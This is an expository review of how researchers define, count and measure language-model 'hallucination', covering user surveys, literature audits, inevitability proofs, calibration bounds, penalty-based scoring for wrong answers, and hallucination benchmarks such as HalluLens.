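Surveys give some idea of what users object to in these errors, but that is different from what they think the word means. Müller and colleagues asked 193 people without professional experience of AI to try to provoke errors with their own prompts, then rate the answers using a questionnaire of ten statements about how reliable they seemed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average ratings were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the ability to verify sources and 0.09 for honest presentation. Participants seemed to mind the misleading manner of the answers more than the mistakes. However, the sessions were designed to produce errors, and Müller and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

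Users make similar complaints without prompting from researchers. Müller and colleagues cite an analysis of app-store reviews in which people described made-up content, missing or invented sources, confident mistakes, and chatbots that did not correct themselves when told to. Each of these complaints is more specific than "hallucination", and a developer could act on it without deciding what to call them all.

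Some people still don't know that language models make these errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that their experience of hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent said it had slightly reduced their trust, and 31 per cent reported a significant loss of trust. Unchanged trust can mean different things, since a person who was already careful has little reason to change. A few of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations before the survey, and probably lost it when the researchers showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT.

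## How definitions steered research

Researchers who build and test language models disagree on what to call a hallucination. The definition they choose affects which outputs they count, which remedies they try, and whether they can prove that a model must hallucinate.

### Counting the definitions

In 2024 Venkit and colleagues published an audit of 103 language-processing papers with hallucination as a main topic. Only 44 defined the word, and they used 31 frameworks, which combined features such as fluency, plausibility and apparent confidence in different ways. The team also surveyed 171 people who work in the field. About 92 per cent called hallucination a weakness, though 12 per cent saw some value in it, for example in creative writing. Müller and colleagues highlight another of the audit's findings, a gap between how researchers define the word and how the people affected experience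 the errors.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, looked beyond computer science. They searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and got 3,753 results, though probably fewer separate papers, since the same article can appear in several databases. From these they collected 333 definitions, which had little in common. Even within translation, one group had described hallucinations as "fluent but inadequate" and another as "abnormal and unrelated".

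Maleki and colleagues deliberately left out "face hallucination", so their review cannot show how common it remained to use "hallucination" in its older sense, as the name of a method. They also had ChatGPT summarize the definitions from each field, so some of the differences they report between fields may come from ChatGPT's wording.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that is narrower but more precise. It examined 91 text-related papers with "hallucination" in their titles, all from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025.

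| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Share of 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a given text | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Kim and colleagues assigned a definition to every paper, while Venkit and colleagues found that most papers had none. The two audits covered different papers, but Kim and colleagues probably had to infer some definitions from what the researchers measured.

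### More chatbots or more use of the word

Venkit and colleagues also searched Scopus, a large research database, for papers that mention hallucination together with AI or language processing. The number of such papers per year changed little for most of the decade after 2013, then rose steeply around 2022 and 2023. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of the term outside computer science before ChatGPT's release.

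Chatbots gave researchers many more false statements to study. Researchers may also have started to say "hallucination" for errors they would once have called something else, such as "fake facts", the term Cao, Wei and colleagues used in 2017. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on false output in one year, and 30 of them use the word "hallucination". A few years later they publish 1,000, and 600 use it. The number of papers using the word has grown twentyfold because research on the subject grew tenfold and the word's share of that research doubled.

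Language-model research overall grew fast enough to explain much of the rise. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that a search for "large language model" and similar terms in the library of the Association for Computing Machinery found 89 publications from 2022, 1,119 from 2023 and 5,074 from 2024. The 2024 total was about four and a half times the 2023 total. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counted 5 papers from 2023 and 20 from 2024 on hallucinations in computer code written by language models, a fourfold increase. With so few papers the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that research on code hallucinations grew faster than the field.

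*LLLMs* (2025) surveyed research on the limitations of language models. From 250,000 papers, it identified 14,648 on the subject, published between 2022 and early 2025, and sorted them by topic. Hallucination was the third most studied limitation, after reasoning and generalization. In papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language processing, each topic's share stayed fairly stable, so hallucination research seems to have grown along with research on the other limitations. Among preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal or conference, the shares of hallucination and several other topics, including security, grew.

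None of these counts isolates the effect of the word. That would require collecting papers on false or unsupported output, whatever term they used for it, and calculating the share that used "hallucination" each year.

The evidence on "faithfulness" and "factuality" has a similar gap. Only about a fifth of the papers in Kim and colleagues' audit define hallucination as unfaithful output, which had been the usual meaning in work on summaries. But the audit covered only papers with "hallucination" in the title, so it would have missed papers on the same errors that used "faithfulness" in the title instead.

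The older terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" both remain in use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how researchers moved from separate definitions for each task to a division between factuality and faithfulness, now often treated as two kinds of hallucination. Some new tests still check statements only against the source. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test for finding hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers, counts a statement as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the paper under review.

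### From definition to remedy

Researchers who checked output against a source often looked for the cause of hallucination in the training data. Ji and colleagues noted that most remedies in translation either cleaned up that data or addressed exposure bias, which arises because a model continues correct text in training but continues its own output, including any mistakes, in use. The task may have shaped these remedies as much as the definition did, since translation researchers had pairs of sentences they could inspect.

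For models that answer from memory, a common remedy is to supply outside information. About 15 per cent of the papers in Kim and colleagues' audit concluded that models needed it. Most of those papers, 11 per cent of the total, had not checked whether the model would answer the question correctly if asked differently.

Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. To classify an error, they ask the model the same question in about ten different wordings, none of which contains a hint. If at least one wording gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the model seems to have the information. If all the answers are wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". If all are wrong but at least one expresses doubt, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

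This use of "confabulation" is almost the reverse of the one in the paper on semantic entropy, though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. There, a model was confabulating when its answers about the drug sotorasib varied between right and wrong. Under the new definition, those wrong answers are semantic illusions. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be confabulating under the new definition but not the old one.

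A lucky guess can also pass the check as knowledge, because one correct answer is enough. In ten tries, a model guessing at random would get a birthday right at least once about 2.7 per cent of the time, and a yes-or-no question 99.9 per cent of the time.

Even so, separating the errors revealed differences that a single hallucination rate would hide. When Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods, those meant to reduce hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Those meant to detect hallucinations flagged expressions of doubt more often than confident errors, even though readers need more help noticing confident errors. Of 24 surveyed researchers who had first-authored hallucination papers, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

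### Any mismatch with the truth

Definitions matter most in mathematical work, where a change of definition can reverse the conclusion. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s), and a computer program could in principle calculate it. A model h hallucinates with respect to f if

for every stage of training i, there is an input s such that h<sub>i</sub>(s) ≠ f(s).

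Any mismatch counts, however implausible. If f(s) is a date, the answer "I don't know" is a mismatch too.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
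| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| The truth, chosen to differ from the bold answers | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues construct a case in which model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for endless lists of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list of models. They list each model once for every stage of its training, so more training does not help.

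They then strengthen the result by allowing free-text answers instead of only yes or no. For each question, they can now choose a true answer that differs from the answers of every model up to that point in the list. Model A is then wrong on every question, model B on every question from the second onward, and so on, so each model makes infinitely many errors. A single model is a list of one, so the result applies to any model that a computer can run.

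The proof takes the models as given and then constructs a ground truth, f, that each of them gets wrong. It shows that no single model can match every possible f, which matters for a system that people expect to solve any problem. The same is true of any other computer program. The theorem does not show that every model must make mistakes about a particular set of facts, such as birthdays or capital cities. The proof assumes that some program can calculate f, and that program would never hallucinate with respect to f.

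A model can also make infinitely many errors that are too rare to notice. If it fails on all inputs longer than a million characters but no others, someone who types short questions will never see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the proof that hallucination is inevitable cannot explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

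Other researchers have nevertheless drawn practical conclusions from the proof. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), Cossio writes that the proof changes the goal from eliminating hallucinations to reducing and managing them, and strengthens the case for outside databases and human checks. These may be good recommendations, but the proof gives them little support because it does not show whether errors will be common or rare. Later work, including *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), also addressed inevitability.

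### How often a calibrated model must invent

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied how often models hallucinate. They considered facts that follow no rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn such a fact only if its training text contains it.

Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated models. OpenAI had measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, but Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to the statements a model generates. If statements are grouped by the probability a calibrated model gives them, each group should be about as common in real text as in the model's output.

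The argument rests on an estimate that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose half of the lunch reports in a large collection describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in it. The next report then has roughly a one-in-two chance of describing a lunch not yet in the collection. If a calibrated model is trained on the collection, about half the lunches it describes will likewise not be in the collection. The model has no way to distinguish real unseen lunches from imaginary ones, and there are vastly more imaginary ones, so nearly all of its new lunches will be false.

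In the simplest version of the result, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ M − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, c measures how miscalibrated the model is, F/H is the ratio of true statements to similar false ones, and n is the number of training documents. If M is 0.5, c is 0.02, there are 100,000 false statements for each true one, and n is one million, the bound is 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.47.

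Kalai and Vempala assume favorable conditions. The training text contains no falsehoods and at most one fact per document, and the model is not given difficult questions. They also assume that no unseen statement is far more likely than the rest. Real models may hallucinate more because their training text contains errors.

The bound applies only to some hallucinations. References to published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent them. By the same reasoning, the bound does not explain why ChatGPT invented court decisions for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, if real decisions of that kind are widely cited. It also does not apply to a summary that departs from its article, because one could compare the two and discard the faulty summary. Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude from their result that hallucination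 is inevitable. Later training can reduce it, but doing so makes the model less calibrated.

### Plausible falsehoods and "I don't know"

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this work. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and also accounts for user questions and the answer "I don't know".

The new version gives a useful bound for birthdays, which the old one does not. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the term 300 × F/H in the old formula is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that much usually leaves a number below zero, and every model has an error rate of at least zero. The new formula for birthdays is

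error rate ≥ S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where S is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, N is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. If S is 0.2, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is about 0.18.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general link between writing statements and judging whether they are valid. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors and uses the model to sort them, accepting as valid those it gives a high enough probability. If the model is calibrated and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. Such a model that missorts 10 per cent of the mixture will make errors in at least about 20 per cent of what it writes.

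This link also covers mistakes not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The letters were in the question, so V3 failed because it was a poor model for the task rather than because it lacked information.

Kalai and colleagues appear to contradict Xu and colleagues by writing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a plausible falsehood, so it never hallucinates by their definition, but it does by Xu and colleagues' definition whenever it declines a question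 that has an answer.

Both results are correct, but engineers could draw opposite lessons from them. Someone who reads only that hallucination is inevitable may see little point in teaching a model to abstain, while the counterexample shows that abstention can prevent every false answer. However, the program in the counterexample can answer only what is on its list. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs of a similar trade-off, in which a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

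### A penalty for wrong answers

Even if abstention can prevent hallucinations, models that have been through later training still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests mark answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 8 right and scores 68, so it ranks higher despite giving 32 false answers.

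Researchers had long studied penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state how confident the model has to be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the average score for a weak guess and for a fairly confident answer. When t is 0 there is no penalty, as in right-or-wrong marking.

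| Required confidence t | Penalty | Answer with a 20% chance | Answer with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score once confidence passed two-thirds, instead of 0.75. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score 68 − 32 × 3 = −28, and the one that abstained would still score 60.

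Several school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's Joint Entrance Examination and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A developer who doesn't know the penalty has to guess how cautious the model should be, whereas a model that can follow a stated threshold could do well across different thresholds.

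Kalai and colleagues also want these rules used in the main tests of mathematics, science and programming, rather than in more hallucination tests. They examined ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination. A developer who reduced hallucinations by making a model abstain more often could therefore lower its scores on almost all of these tests.

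The proposal came out in September 2025. That November, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reported that the most widely cited tests still used right-or-wrong marking. This may not have been an independent check, because all eight tests the paper names are among the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined. Two months was also little time to change a test. It is unclear whether any of the main tests had adopted the penalties by late 2026.

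Some researchers applied the idea to training instead. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut the number of wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The subtitle of *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), "Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining", treats the two as alternatives, which makes sense only if abstaining is not itself a hallucination.

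### Tests named after hallucination

Researchers have also built tests specifically for hallucination, and these tests depend directly on how the term is defined. In SHROOM, a 2024 competition, teams tried to detect hallucinations in the output of language programs. According to the organizers' report, *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), people disagreed about what counted as one. The best systems misclassified about one item in six, and on items that divided the human judges, they did no better than random guessing. Some of those failures may be due more to the definition than to the systems, since there was no agreed answer.

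In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ziwei Ji (first author of the 2022 survey) and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguity by separating hallucination from factuality. They counted output as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and they judged factuality against the real world.

In their first example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 this answer was out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In the second, a model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, it answers "Paris", which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

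This distinction leads to different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain reduces hallucinations but gives it no new knowledge, while access to current documents can correct an outdated answer. On this view, the right remedy for the first BlenderBot's claim that Tom Brady still played for the New England Patriots was newer information rather than training to abstain.

*HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but moved the boundary between them. Its intrinsic hallucinations include anything the input does not support, and its extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. The "2016" in the summary about the London mayoral election was extrinsic by the 2022 survey's definition but would be intrinsic in *HalluLens*.

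Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot usually check an answer against it. Bang and colleagues instead ask questions based on Wikipedia, which they assume is in most leading models' training data. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary bookshop in Hong Kong, and the model should decline to answer these questions. They generate new questions for each test so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

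Under this definition, a false statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A developer could in principle lower a model's hallucination rate by adding false documents that agree with its mistakes to the training data. The Wikipedia questions would still detect many of these mistakes, but only because the test uses a fairly reliable encyclopedia in place of the training data.

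| Definition | "I don't know" in reply to a question that has an answer | A popular myth repeated from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues, 2025 | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that the training data contains no falsehoods. A false answer then cannot agree with the data, so their bound also holds for hallucinations as Bang and colleagues define them. Real training data contains many myths, so the two definitions give different counts of hallucinations in practice.

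Other researchers have begun to use the *HalluLens* tasks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* combines all three with RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported words. It also adopts the distinction between hallucination and factuality, so its hallucination rates cannot be compared directly with those in the 40 per cent of papers that, by Kim and colleagues' count, treat any factual error as a hallucination.
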